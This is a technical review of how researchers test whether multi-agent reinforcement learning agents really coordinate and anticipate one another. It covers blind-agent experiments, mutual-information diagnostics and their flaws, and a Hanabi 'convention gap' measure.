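Some researchers call agents "blind" even if they can sense their own state. The agents in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023) could sense their own movement, and they used this and a long memory to reach about 95% of their goals in unfamiliar buildings. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained blind cooks to play Overcooked with partners that ranged from competent to erratic. The cooks sensed their own position, their orientation and whatever they were holding, but nothing about their partner. With partners they had never met, recurrent cooks that had trained with a variety of partners delivered 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for recurrent cooks that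 had trained with only one partner and 1.08 for cooks without memory.

A cook that gets nothing from the pot has some evidence that its partner is slow, even if it never sees the partner. Mon-Williams and colleagues conclude that their blind cooks model their partners' abilities. The scores alone would also fit a single robust routine that works with both good and bad partners, and a memoryless cook that senses only its own square may lose track of what it was doing. Still, an agent that can sense the effects of its partner's work can base predictions on them, so its success does not rule out anticipation.

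### The Prediction Game

Tessera and colleagues removed every such clue in their 2025 paper, using a game in which the agents' only job is to predict one another. The *Prediction Game* has four agents in a ring. At each step, an agent sees the previous actions of its two neighbours. It then chooses an action of its own and guesses what each of the other three is choosing at the same moment. The agents share a reward for accuracy:

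$$R_t = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i \in N} \mathbb{I}\left[\hat{a}_t^{-i} = \tilde{a}_t^{-i}\right]$$

In the fraction, $N$ is the number of agents, $\hat{a}_t^{-i}$ is agent $i$'s guesses of the other agents' actions, and $\tilde{a}_t^{-i}$ is the actions they took. $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one.

An agent's action matters only because the others have to guess it. The team can therefore do well without any skill at prediction, as long as each agent is easy to predict. If every agent repeats one action forever and the others have learned which one, all the guesses are right. With four agents and four possible actions, there are 4⁴ = 256 such arrangements. All are equally good, so the team's choice among them is arbitrary.

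The researchers trained feed-forward and recurrent agents, each in a sighted and a blind version, with 10 seeds per version. Every agent had its own network and learned separately. The blind agents did not even receive their own past actions. After training, the researchers replaced two of the four agents with fixed ones that cycle through their actions, and tested the remaining two without further learning.

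| Agents | With training partners | With two fixed partners | Half of the original score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, sighted | 9.97 | 4.80 | 4.99 |
| Feed-forward, sighted | 9.59 | 4.04 | 4.80 |
| Recurrent, blind | 8.94 | 4.57 | 4.47 |
| Feed-forward, blind | 9.23 | 4.62 | 4.62 |

The blind feed-forward agents must have reached 9.23 by each repeating a single action almost all the time, because their action probabilities cannot change during an episode. The sighted agents also stuck to particular patterns of action over 1,000 evaluation episodes, although they could observe each other. The mutual information between their observations and actions was also low compared with the possible maximum of 8 bits, which corresponds to four choices per step (one action and three guesses) at 2 bits each.

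Blind agents scored lower than sighted ones, by 10% among recurrent agents and 4% among feed-forward agents, and the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. The sighted agents may have used what they saw a little, or the observations may only have made training easier.

Tessera and colleagues call the fall after the replacement drastic and take it as proof that the conventions were brittle. But much of that fall was unavoidable for any agent that kept to its convention. Each remaining learner makes one guess about its fellow learner and two about the fixed agents. If both learners carry on as before, the first guess is always right. The fixed agents go through all four actions in turn, so an unchanging guess about either of them is right about a quarter of the time. The share of the score that survives is

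$$\frac{1 + 2 \times \tfrac{1}{4}}{3} = \frac{1}{2}$$

This assumes that each guess earns its own reward and that the reported score counts only the learners' guesses. The paper's formula could also mean that an agent earns a reward only if all three guesses are right, but then the agents would have kept only a sixteenth of their score (1 × ¼ × ¼), and they kept far more.

The blind agents kept almost exactly half of their original score. Their convention evidently still worked between the two remaining learners but did not cover the newcomers. The sighted agents did no better, although they could have seen a neighbour cycling through its actions. The sighted feed-forward agents may even have done worse than an undisturbed convention would have, perhaps because the unfamiliar observations disrupted their behaviour, but their confidence interval (3.26 to 4.81) just includes half of their original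 score.

### Partners that cannot be talked into a convention

In the decisive condition, the researchers trained new agents from scratch with two fixed partners already on the team. At time step $t$, fixed agent $i$ takes the action

$$a^i(t) = \left((i \bmod A) + \left\lfloor \frac{t}{k_i} \right\rfloor + \phi_i\right) \bmod A$$

where $A$ is the number of actions, $k_i$ is the number of steps for which the agent holds each action, and $\phi_i$ is a phase drawn at random at the start of every episode. With four actions, $k_i = 3$ and a phase of 1, agent 0 plays 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 0, 0, 0 and starts again.

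A learner's network limits what it can do with such a partner. A blind agent that counts steps can predict when the partner's action will change, but not which action it is. A sighted agent without memory can predict that the partner will repeat its last action, which is right two times in three and wrong at every change. A recurrent agent that has learned when the action changes needs to see only one action to predict all the rest.

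Recurrent agents learned to predict the fixed partners, feed-forward agents did worse, and blind agents failed. The mutual information between actions and observations, and between actions and the recurrent agents' internal state, was much higher than before.

The networks and the learning method were the same as in the first experiment, where the recurrent agents settled on a convention. Those agents were already capable of tracking a partner, but training gave them little reason to do it. When all four agents learn together, an agent can raise the shared reward by becoming easier to predict, and holding still is much simpler to learn than tracking three others. A fixed partner never becomes easier to predict, so an agent can score more only by watching it. The task therefore determines which of the mechanisms available to an agent is worth learning. Architecture still matters because it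 determines which mechanisms are available, and the feed-forward agents did less well on the same task. Mon-Williams and colleagues found something similar in a version of Overcooked where the cooks could see. Their recurrent agents' internal states held much less information about a partner's speed when the agents could not influence which job the partner did.

However, the new condition both stopped the partners from adapting and made their behaviour vary between episodes. Without the random phase, a blind recurrent agent could have memorised the partners' whole sequence and guessed correctly, so non-adaptive partners alone would not force an agent to observe them. Even the random phase is weaker than Tessera and colleagues suggest. They put the chance of guessing a fixed partner's first action at one in four, but the phase takes only $k_i$ different values. When $k_i$ is 3, only three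 first actions are possible, and a blind agent that counts steps could be right a third of the time.

The recurrent agents meet the definition of anticipation, since their guesses depend on what the current partner has done in this episode. But the anticipation is modest, because the partners follow fixed patterns and don't respond to the learners. Predicting them is closer to learning the timing of a traffic light than to working out another agent's strategy.

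### Fixed scripts in StarCraft

*SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2022) had already exposed a similar weakness in a popular benchmark, the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), by training open-loop policies. In each of SMAC's 14 scenarios, every agent controls one unit of an army fighting the game's built-in opponent. Under the open-loop policies, each agent knew only the time step and which unit it controlled.

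Such a team can play perfectly if the battle always starts the same way and nothing is left to chance. Suppose someone records every unit's actions as the best possible team plays the battle with full use of its observations. Replaying those actions would produce exactly the same battle, because nothing else can vary. The units would appear to concentrate their fire and cover each other, although none was responding to anything.

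SMAC was close to this extreme. With the training method MAPPO, open-loop teams did as well as fully sighted ones in several scenarios. In others, including a battle of 27 units against 30, they won often but clearly less often than sighted teams. The researchers then tried a second method, QMIX, on the scenarios that MAPPO had not completely solved. In all but four scenarios, at least one of the two methods learned a good open-loop policy.

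An open-loop team's failure to learn a scenario is weak evidence that the scenario requires observations. In one scenario, where two units face 64, the open-loop team trained with MAPPO learned nothing, while the one trained with QMIX performed well. A researcher who had tried only MAPPO might have concluded that observations were necessary. The four remaining scenarios may likewise have open-loop solutions that neither method found.

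Ellis and colleagues also tried to reproduce trained QMIX teams' estimates of future reward from the time step alone. For most of an episode, the error was only 5–10% of the average estimate. This is weaker evidence than the win rates, because the choice between two actions can depend on a difference smaller than that error.

The new benchmark, SMACv2, randomises the units in each team and their starting positions. Open-loop teams learned no good policy on any of its maps, including those where teams that could see often won. Agents therefore need to look to do well on SMACv2, but a unit could do this by watching the enemy and ignoring its teammates. In a harder variant, only the first unit to spot an enemy is sure of seeing it, and any that can't see it have to work out where to aim from that unit's behaviour. Teams struggled to reach even modest win rates when the other units could never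 see the enemy, while some came close to solving the task when all units could.

### Blind limbs in MaBrax

MaBrax divides the joints of a simulated robot among several agents and rewards them all for moving forward. Tessera and colleagues also tested blind teams in MaBrax, with 16 seeds per robot, and the teams still earned non-trivial returns in a range of configurations. These agents received even less information than the open-loop StarCraft teams, which were given the time step.

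Experiments with a single controller suggest how limbs can cooperate without sensing one another. Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, moved each joint of five simulated robots with a simple oscillator:

$$q_i(t) = a_i \sin(\theta_i(t) + \varphi_i) + b_i$$

The desired position $q_i$ of joint $i$ swings around a midpoint $b_i$ with amplitude $a_i$, and the phase shift $\varphi_i$ sets its timing relative to the other joints. With about a dozen tuned numbers and no sensors, the oscillators performed about as well as PPO, a standard learning method, but not as well as SAC, a stronger one. If each joint were controlled by a different agent, the walking robot would look like a well-coordinated team. The agents would rely on a shared rhythm, and delaying every joint by the same amount would presumably work just as well, so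 the exact timing would be a convention.

Unlike a blind feed-forward agent, a blind recurrent agent can produce a rhythm like this from its changing internal state. Some of the blind teams' returns may also come from not falling over rather than from walking, because the standard single-controller versions of these tasks include a bonus for staying "alive".

### Removal before and after training

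If an agent trained without observations succeeds at a task, the task has a solution that needs no observations, but agents that can see may have found a different one. To learn whether a trained policy uses some information, researchers have to remove that information after training. In the Prediction Game, for example, they could freeze the sighted agents' observations at a constant value and see whether the score fell.

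The two tests can give opposite results for the same input. When Raffin and colleagues added noise to one sensor of their simulated robots, the performance of the trained SAC policies deteriorated rapidly. SAC policies trained with this noise from the beginning learned to ignore the sensor and still did well. The original policies depended on a sensor that the task did not require. Similarly, two robots might collide when their sensors fail even though a keep-right rule would have been enough to get them through the corridor.

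A fall in the score when information is removed after training is also ambiguous. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) points out that a network may do badly with part of its input removed because it needed the information, or because it has never seen inputs with holes in them. The paper proposes removing the information and retraining the network. Retraining makes the altered inputs familiar, but the retrained network may solve the task in another way, so its score again shows whether the task can be done without the information.

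The two tests can give very different results. *MemJev* (2026) ran both on the memory of a single agent, which completed 57.3% of its tasks with its memory intact. Clearing the memory at every decision, leaving only the last eight video frames, reduced success to 26.8%. A version trained with only the last eight frames reached 38.2%. Both versions had the same information at test time, so the difference of 11.4 percentage points reflects how much the first had come to rely on its memory, not what the tasks required.

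Comparisons between recurrent and feed-forward agents need a further control, because adding memory can change a score even when there is nothing to remember. *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* (2025) calls this effect *memory bias* and measures it on tasks where the agent can see everything relevant. In the Prediction Game, the blind recurrent agents scored slightly lower than the blind feed-forward ones (8.94 against 9.23) although neither had any observations to remember, which hints at the same effect.

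Agents without memory in their networks may still be able to see a record of past play. In Hanabi, Tessera and colleagues found that feed-forward agents scored almost the same as recurrent ones, but the agents could see the entire discard pile at every turn, so even an agent without memory had a partial record of what its partner had done. In a later audit of 37 scenarios, Tessera and colleagues found a reliable benefit from memory in only 16.

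## Measuring statistical dependence between agents' actions

Removing information from agents' observations often requires retraining them. A less compute-intensive approach is to record trained agents as they play and calculate how strongly each agent's actions depend on what it sees, what it remembers and what its partner does. In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera and colleagues define six such measures, called diagnostics, and apply them to 37 scenarios from widely used test environments.

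### The six diagnostics

The first diagnostic compares the scores of recurrent agents with those of feed-forward agents. The researchers train both kinds with the same seeds and settings, then use a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check whether the recurrent agents reliably score better.

The other five use mutual information. Four use its conditional form, $I(X;Y \mid Z)$, which is how much knowing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$ when $Z$ is already known. In the table, $O_t^i$ is what agent $i$ observes at step $t$, $A_t^i$ is its action, and $H_t^i$ is its memory. $\tau_{t-1}^i$ is its record of observations and actions up to the previous step, and $K_t^i$ is that record plus the current observation. The network's internal state substitutes for the memory and the record in recurrent agents, and a window of recent steps substitutes for them in feed-forward agents.

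| Diagnostic | Formula | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| Memory–reactive gap | $J(\pi_{\text{RNN}}) - J(\pi_{\text{FF}})$ | How much more agents score when they have memory |
| Observation–action relevance | $I(O_t^i; A_t^i)$ | How well an agent's current observation predicts its action |
| History–action relevance | $I(H_t^i; A_t^i \mid O_t^i)$ | How much the agent's memory adds to that prediction |
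| Private information flow | $I(K_t^i; A_t^j \mid K_t^j)$ | How much agent $i$'s information helps to predict agent $j$'s action, beyond everything $j$ itself has seen and done |
| Same-step action coupling | $I(A_t^i; A_t^j \mid O_t^i, O_t^j)$ | How much one agent's action reveals about the other's at the same moment, once both current observations are known |
| Directed action information | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} I(\tau_{t-1}^i; A_t^j \mid \tau_{t-1}^j)$ | How much agent $i$'s past helps to predict agent $j$'s next action, beyond $j$'s own past |

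The researchers divide each of the last five measures by the uncertainty it could have removed, so the result runs from 0 (no help) to 1 (perfect prediction). This fails for the purest conventions, in which every agent repeats one action forever, as the blind agents in the Prediction Game nearly did. There is then no uncertainty to remove, and the calculation divides zero by zero. Several MaBrax results are undefined because the agents' actions had stopped varying.

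The last diagnostic adapts *directed information*, which, according to *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025), goes back to Marko's 1973 theory of two-way communication. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the form that James Massey introduced in 1990:

$$I(X^T \to Y^T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} I(X^t; Y_t \mid Y^{t-1})$$

Here $X^t$ means the sequence $X_1, \dots, X_t$. Unlike mutual information, directed information from $X$ to $Y$ can differ from directed information from $Y$ to $X$. Massey's sum includes the source's current value, but Tessera and colleagues stop at the previous step so that simultaneous moves do not count.

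### Four pairs of robots

Suppose two robots each go left or right at every step. Both alternate between left and right, keeping time with an internal clock that neither can observe. Over many steps, each direction is equally common and one robot's move can always be predicted from the other's, so the mutual information between their moves at the same step is one bit. But each robot's next move can also be predicted from its own last move, so its partner's past moves add no information and the directed information is zero.

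In the second pair, X moves at random and Y copies X's last move. Their moves at any one step are independent, so the same-step coupling is zero. X's last move fully determines Y's next move, which Y's own past doesn't help predict. From the second step on, the directed information is therefore one bit per step from X to Y and zero from Y to X.

If an experimenter forces X to go left when it would have gone right, Y in the alternating pair keeps to its schedule, so the two moves don't match. In the copying pair, Y goes left at the next step. Forcing Y has no effect on X in either pair. So far, directed information is consistent with the results of these interventions, but same-step coupling is not.

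That agreement does not hold for two more pairs. In the third pair, both robots follow the same random signal, but X receives it one step earlier. X's past predicts Y's next move exactly as in the copying pair, but forcing X's move does not change Y's, because Y responds to the signal. In the fourth pair, each robot copies the other's last move. *Quantifying causal influences* (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2013) discusses this case. Y's next move will copy X's last move, which copied Y's move from two steps ago, so Y's own past already predicts its next move. After the opening moves, the directed information is zero in both directions, although each robot's behaviour depends entirely on the other's.

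| Pair | Same-step coupling | Directed information from X to Y | Y's response when the experimenter forces X's move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both alternate on a hidden clock | 1 bit | 0 | None |
| Y copies X's last random move | 0 | About 1 bit | Copies the forced move |
| Both follow one random signal, Y a step later | 0 | About 1 bit | None |
| Each copies the other's last move | 0 | About 0 | Copies the forced move |

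Larger teams add another difficulty, because the diagnostics compare agents two at a time. *Information Flows?* (2015), a critique of a closely related measure called transfer entropy, includes a case in which two sequences jointly determine a third. Suppose a third robot goes left whenever X and Y have just made the same move, and right otherwise. If X and Y move at random, neither one's past alone helps predict the third robot's move, so both directed measures are zero. Yet forcing either X or Y to change its move always changes the third robot's move. Information decomposition, which researchers have used on groups of language models, is meant to detect such joint effects.

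The alternating pair's one bit also depends on what the measure takes as known. If the clock were visible, each robot's observation would predict both moves, and the same-step coupling would fall to zero with no change in behaviour. A conservation law that Massey and Massey proved in 2005 gives another way to see this. Separating the simultaneous part, one can write it as

$$I(X^T;Y^T) = \sum_t I(X^{t-1};Y_t \mid Y^{t-1}) + \sum_t I(Y^{t-1};X_t \mid X^{t-1}) + \sum_t I(X_t;Y_t \mid X^{t-1},Y^{t-1})$$

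The first two sums are the directed information from each agent to the other, and the third is the information that their simultaneous moves share given both agents' past actions. If the hidden clock is equally likely to start on either side, the two action sequences share one bit in total, all of it at the first step. Same-step coupling doesn't condition on past actions, so it counts that bit again at every step.

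### The audit of 37 scenarios

Tessera and colleagues trained agents with ten seeds and two methods, IPPO and MAPPO. In IPPO, each agent has its own *critic*, a network that estimates future reward during training, while MAPPO uses a centralised critic. They trained both recurrent and feed-forward agents with each method, which gave four configurations for most scenarios. They then compared each mutual-information measure with a *permutation baseline*, its average value after shuffling the order of each agent's actions within every episode. They counted a scenario as showing private information flow, same-step coupling or directed dependence if the corresponding measure exceeded its baseline for any agent in any configuration.

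In the table, the Multi-Particle Environments are simple games with moving dots, and SMAX is a fast reimplementation of the StarCraft challenge.

| Environment | Scenarios | Memory helps | Private information flow | Same-step coupling | Directed dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Particle Environments | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| SMAX, original maps | 9 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| SMAX, randomised maps | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
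| MaBrax | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Hanabi | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Overcooked | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| OvercookedV2 | 11 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| **Total** | **37** | **16** | **26** | **24** | **30** |

History–action relevance exceeded its baseline in all 37 scenarios, but memory improved the score in only 16. Tessera and colleagues conclude that agents often track past information that gives them no advantage. Memory may also have failed to help because the recurrent networks were harder to train. In the original Asymmetric Advantages kitchen, where the agents can see everything, recurrent agents scored a median of 220 points less than feed-forward ones.

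The three Multi-Particle games show how a task's design affects the measures. Directed information was highest, above 0.15, in Speaker–Listener, where a stationary speaker sees which landmark is the goal and must guide a listener using only three symbols. History–action relevance and private information flow were highest in Simple Spread, where agents must cover different landmarks without communicating. In Simple Reference, which provides the goal information at every step and has a ten-symbol channel, history–action relevance was only about 0.06.

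The researchers followed up one of these contrasts with a robustness test, adding random noise to the observations of feed-forward agents, up to half of each input's normal standard deviation. Scores fell more in Simple Spread than in Simple Reference, which is consistent with Simple Spread's higher observation–action relevance. With only two games, this agreement could be a coincidence. The noise also affected observations of both landmarks and partners, so the test does not show that the agents relied on observing each other.

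Tessera and colleagues use the two versions of Overcooked as a check on private information flow. Gessler and colleagues designed OvercookedV2 with restricted views, hidden recipes and optional randomness. Private information flow appeared in one of the five original kitchens and nine of the eleven in OvercookedV2, and directed dependence appeared in two of the five and all eleven. The comparison is not clean. Five of the eleven kitchens are the originals running in the new version, and since only six are new, at least three of the originals must show private information flow there, up from one. The original Overcooked also had only two configurations, both using IPPO, while OvercookedV2 had four and so twice as many chances to exceed the baseline.

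Memory barely helped in Hanabi, where the recurrent agents' median advantage was an unreliable 0.28 points. The visible discard pile may not be the only reason. The default observation in the environment that *The Hanabi Challenge* released also lists everything that earlier hints have revealed about each card. *The Hanabi Challenge* included this list because people tend to find remembering cards an uninteresting distraction. The list records that a card is green, but not that the partner named its colour when doing so meant "play it". Memory could still help with such conventions, although these agents did not benefit from it.

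### Checking the estimates against known values

Some of the true values are known in advance. A feed-forward agent chooses its action from its current observation alone, so its history–action relevance must be zero. Once both observations are known, two feed-forward agents act independently, so their same-step coupling must also be zero. Private information flow should be zero for recurrent agents too. An agent can act only on what it has itself observed and remembered, so that

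$$\Pr(A_t^j \mid K_t^i, K_t^j) = \pi^j(A_t^j \mid K_t^j)$$

and agent $i$'s information drops out. The copying robot is an example. Once its observation of X's last move is known, nothing else about X helps to predict it.

The published estimates are often well above zero. When four feed-forward agents trained with IPPO share control of MaBrax's simulated ant, their history–action relevance is 0.46 and their private information flow is 0.50. For recurrent agents, the values are 0.02 and 0.01. By these figures, the agents without memory depend on their history far more than the agents with memory do.

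Imperfect conditioning probably explains the private information flow found in 26 scenarios. The method estimates mutual information from nearest neighbours, so it compares moments when the observations were similar, not identical. An agent's history, or its partner's view, can then supply details that this comparison misses. In that case, the measured flow reflects how observations overlap and how well the estimator handles them. The change between the Overcooked versions may reflect a real difference in these factors, but it does not show that agents act on information that only their partners have.

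Same-step coupling in the original Overcooked is equally doubtful. Values exceeded the baseline in all five kitchens, but they were only 0.01 to 0.02, and in every kitchen the feed-forward agents, whose true value is zero, had values at least as high as the recurrent agents. Tessera and colleagues interpret the pattern as a sign of rigid positional conventions. However, Gessler and colleagues found that swapping partners barely reduced performance in two of these kitchens, so any convention there must be shared across separate training runs.

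Directed action information is not known in advance to be zero, because it leaves out agent $j$'s current observation. Agent $i$'s past can help predict what $j$ is about to see, and therefore what $j$ will do. Directed action information is thus the most informative of the three measures, but a nonzero value could mean either that $i$ influenced $j$ or that $i$ saw the same events earlier.

### What shuffling removes

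A permutation baseline should give the estimator's value when the dependence being tested is absent and everything else is unchanged. Shuffling each agent's actions removes much more than that dependence, including the link between an agent's action and its own observation. If the estimator counts part of that link as dependence on a partner, the error inflates the estimate from the real data but not the baseline.

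*Conditional independence testing based on a nearest-neighbor estimator of conditional mutual information* (Runge, 2017) showed in simulations that a full shuffle produces baseline values that are too low, which leads to false positives. Runge instead exchanged values only between moments when the known variable, here the observation, was similar. Exchanging values among the five to ten nearest neighbours gave well-calibrated tests.

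Shuffling also destroys the patterns in each agent's own sequence of actions. *JIDT* (2014), which describes a software toolkit for measures of this kind, requires shuffled data to preserve the way the target depends on its own past. For example, suppose a robot holds each move for so long that its past leaves only 0.05 bits of uncertainty about its next move. An estimation error of 0.01 bits, divided by that uncertainty, gives a normalised score of 0.2. Shuffling raises the uncertainty to a full bit, so the same error gives a score of only 0.01.

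*JIDT* suggests alternatives, such as pairing one agent's record with its partner's record from another episode. This preserves the pattern of each agent's actions over time and removes only the links between the agents within an episode. If the alternating robots always start on the same side, their moves match just as well across episodes, so the baseline is also one bit. The excess is then zero, which is correct because neither robot was responding to the other.

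The threshold is also lenient. If there is no dependence and an estimate is equally likely to fall above or below the baseline's mean, each comparison has a 50% chance of passing. With four independent configurations, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − (½)⁴, or about 94%. With the two configurations in the original Overcooked, it is 75%. On these assumptions, about 34 of the 37 scenarios would pass by luck, which is more than the audit reports for any of the three measures of dependence between agents. The real errors evidently do not fit these assumptions, perhaps because configurations of the same scenario share the estimator's biases. The calculation shows that exceeding the mean provides no known protection against false positives, though it does not show that the findings are noise.

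Tessera and colleagues call their procedure conservative because it declares a property absent only if no agent in any configuration displays it. A single agent in one configuration is therefore enough for the property to count as present. Runge instead calculates a p-value, the share of 1,000 shuffled values that are at least as large as the real one. The example for *dec pomdp diagnostics*, a software package that implements the measures, uses only five shuffles and rejects a value of 0.0430 because it is below the baseline of 0.0442. A gap that small could easily change sign with another set of shuffles.

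### Same-step coupling when players take turns

In Hanabi, the players never act at the same time. JaxMARL, a library of environments that includes Hanabi, gives the waiting player a dummy action. If the observations show whose turn it is, one of the two actions is always known to be the dummy, so it shares no information with the other action and the same-step coupling is zero whatever conventions the players have. If the observations did not show whose turn it was, each dummy action would reveal that the other player was acting, and the measure would include at least one bit from the turn-taking that the rules impose.

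Neither result would depend on what the players had learned, so the absence of same-step coupling in Hanabi is not evidence for or against conventions. The useful comparison is between a hint and the partner's next move. Directed information includes that comparison and exceeded its baseline in Hanabi, but either a convention or a literal reading of the hint would produce such dependence.

### Dependence without teamwork

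*Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (Atif, Atif and colleagues, 2026) shows how a shared habit can look like teamwork. Two predators hunted two prey on a grid, and the researchers measured how much one predator's move revealed about the other's in the same situation, minus a shuffled baseline. They found that this value rises whenever both predators react to the same situation, even if neither responds to the other.

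On an 8×8 grid, the agents had explored so little that most of their moves were choices among untried actions with equal estimated values. Some versions of the program broke these ties at random, while others took the first action on the list, a move to the right. Predators that shared the first-action rule showed more dependence in all 12 combinations of learning method and physical limits. However, they did not catch prey together more often than random predators would, or gain from hunting as a pair, in any of the combinations. Their shared drift to the right came from the tie-breaking rule and solved no coordination problem, so it was not a convention in Lewis's sense.

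To guard against this mistake, the researchers also tested whether the pair caught more prey than its members' separate contributions would explain. They measured how many more captures per step the pair made than two random predators, then subtracted the gain each member made when hunting with a random partner, so two independent hunters would score zero.

Tessera and colleagues warn that their measures describe statistical dependence, not causation, and that low values do not rule out structured coordination. The first warning is hard to reconcile with their decision rule for directed information, which treats a value above the baseline as a sign of "genuine causal influence from past actions". They add that the results describe agents trained with IPPO and MAPPO, not the scenarios themselves, and that other algorithms could produce different profiles. They also note that the estimates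 are biased in small samples, especially with long histories or many possible actions, and advise caution with borderline cases.

### An earlier test with a replaced partner

Eight years before the audit, *Measuring collaborative emergent behavior in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Barton, Waytowich et al., 2018) combined a measure of dependence with an intervention. Three predators chased a prey whose top speed was 25% higher than theirs, and all three earned a reward when any of them touched it. The learning predators trained with MADDPG, a method whose critics see every agent's state and actions. The paper compared them with programmed "Chasers", which each headed straight for the prey, and programmed "Spring" predators, which did the same while simulated springs tied their movements together.

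*Convergent cross mapping*, a test of dependence between agents' actions, comes from ecology. If one animal's movements drive another's, the second animal's path contains information about the first's. A model built from the second animal's path should therefore reconstruct the first's, and become more accurate as it uses more of the recording. "Convergent" refers to this improvement.

Predators that chase the same prey will move in related ways even if they ignore each other. To remove the prey as a common cause, Barton and colleagues replaced one predator's behaviour during testing with the motion of a double pendulum, which did not depend on the prey. Any trace of the pendulum's motion in the other predators' paths would then suggest that the replaced predator had influenced them.

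The test correctly detected strong influence among the Spring predators and none among the Chasers. It detected very little among the MADDPG predators, although they had by far the highest average reward, 13.70 on the paper's log scale, compared with 4.29 for the Spring predators and 1.85 for the Chasers. Barton and colleagues concluded that good performance did not necessarily indicate coordinated behaviour.

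The result does not show that the learned predators ignored each other in normal play. They had trained with partners that hunted, so they may have responded to a hunting partner but not to one that swung like a pendulum. The test episodes were also 80 times as long as those in training. A replacement partner that still chased the prey, but from a side the experimenter chose at random, would have been closer to what the predators had learned to handle.

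A follow-up paper, *Coordination-driven learning in multi-agent problem spaces* (2018), proposed adding convergent cross mapping to the training objective, so that agents would learn to reach a chosen level of coordination as well as a high score. It suggested varying that level in experiments, since the best amount of coordination probably lies between the extremes. The earlier rewards also give reason not to simply maximize coordination, because the Spring predators had the strongest coupling but scored far below predators that showed hardly any.

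## Comparing play with what the messages literally say

A measure of dependence cannot show whether a Hanabi player reads a hint literally or through a convention. In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) calculate exactly how often the cards players chose should have failed if hints meant only what the rules guarantee, then subtract how often those cards did fail.

### The rules and the literal calculation

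A Hanabi deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and a single 5. The players build one stack per colour, from 1 up to 5, and score a point for every card they add. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards facing outwards, so that only the partner can see them. A turn consists of one of three actions:

- *Play* a card. If it is the next card for its colour's stack, it stays there. Otherwise the team loses one of its three lives, and losing the third ends the game with a score of zero.
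- *Hint*, by naming a colour or a rank and pointing out every card in the partner's hand that matches. At least one card must match, and the hint costs one of eight shared tokens.
- *Discard* a card, which recovers a token.

After playing or discarding a card, a player draws a replacement. Because tokens are scarce, a team does better if its hints convey more than a colour or a rank.

Fukushima and colleagues illustrate the literal calculation with a card that earlier hints have narrowed down to red or blue and to ranks 2 to 5. The red stack is at 1 and the blue stack is at 3. In the partner's hand and the discard pile, the player can see one red 2, one red 3, one red 4 and one blue 3. Subtracting every visible copy, including those on the stacks, leaves eight possibilities:

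| Card | Copies in the deck | Copies in view | Copies left | Playable now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Red 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Red 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Red 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | No |
| Blue 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Blue 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | No |
| Blue 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | Yes |
| Blue 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | No |

Only three of the eight are playable, so the card fails with probability 5/8, or 62.5%.

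Hints about the player's other cards can change this figure. If the player also holds a card that must be a blue 4, for instance, only one blue 4 is left for the card in question. The full calculation therefore runs over whole hands:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{\sum_{x\,:\,x_k\ \text{unplayable}} W(x)}{\sum_{x} W(x)}$$

Here $x$ is a hand that fits all the hints, $x_k$ is the card the player is about to play, and $W(x)$ counts the ways of dealing that hand from the cards out of view. The *convention gap* over $N$ plays is the average predicted failure minus the observed failure rate:

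$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat{p}_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if play $i$ failed and 0 if it succeeded. If a player made 100 plays like the one in the example and 10 of them failed, the gap would be 62.5 − 10 = 52.5 percentage points.

### When the gap must be zero

Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap tends to zero over many games if three conditions hold:

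1. The shuffle is fair.
2. The partner's choices depend on the order of the deck only through their literal results, such as which cards a hint touches.
3. The player decides what to play only from the record of the game and the cards in view, without side information such as a chat message.

The second condition is the demanding one. If $c$ is the partner's choice, $Z$ the order of the whole deck, $\ell$ the literal result and $H$ the record so far, it requires

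$$\Pr(c \mid Z, H) = \varphi(c, \ell, H)$$

for some function $\varphi$. The proof applies Bayes' rule to all the deck orders that fit what the player has seen. A fair shuffle makes them equally likely at the start. The partner's actions have the same literal results in every one of them, so by the second condition the partner would have chosen those actions with the same probability whichever order was the true one. The player's own decisions provide no clue either, by the third condition. The orders therefore remain equally likely, and the card's true chance of failing is the share of them in which it is unplayable, which is $\hat{p}$. This holds however cautious or reckless the player is.

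A partner meets the second condition by picking one of the player's five cards at random and tossing a coin to decide whether to name its colour or its rank. If two of the cards are green, the chance of a "green" hint is ½ × 2/5 = 1/5, whatever the other three are. A partner that chooses evenly among all legal hints narrowly fails the condition, because any hint is then slight evidence that the hand has repeated colours or ranks. A hand with five colours and five ranks allows ten different hints, so each has a chance of 1/10, while a hand with two colours and three ranks allows five, so each has a chance of 1/5. Fukushima and colleagues simulated both kinds of partner. They measured a gap of −0.01 percentage points over 2.06 million plays with partners that met the condition, and between 0.10 and 0.53 with partners that chose evenly among legal hints.

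If the shuffle is fair and the player has no side information, a gap that persists over many games shows that the partner's choices conveyed more than their literal content. A gap of zero is much less conclusive, because a player who only plays cards that are certain to succeed has a gap of exactly zero however informative the partner is, and because positive gaps in some situations can cancel negative ones in others.

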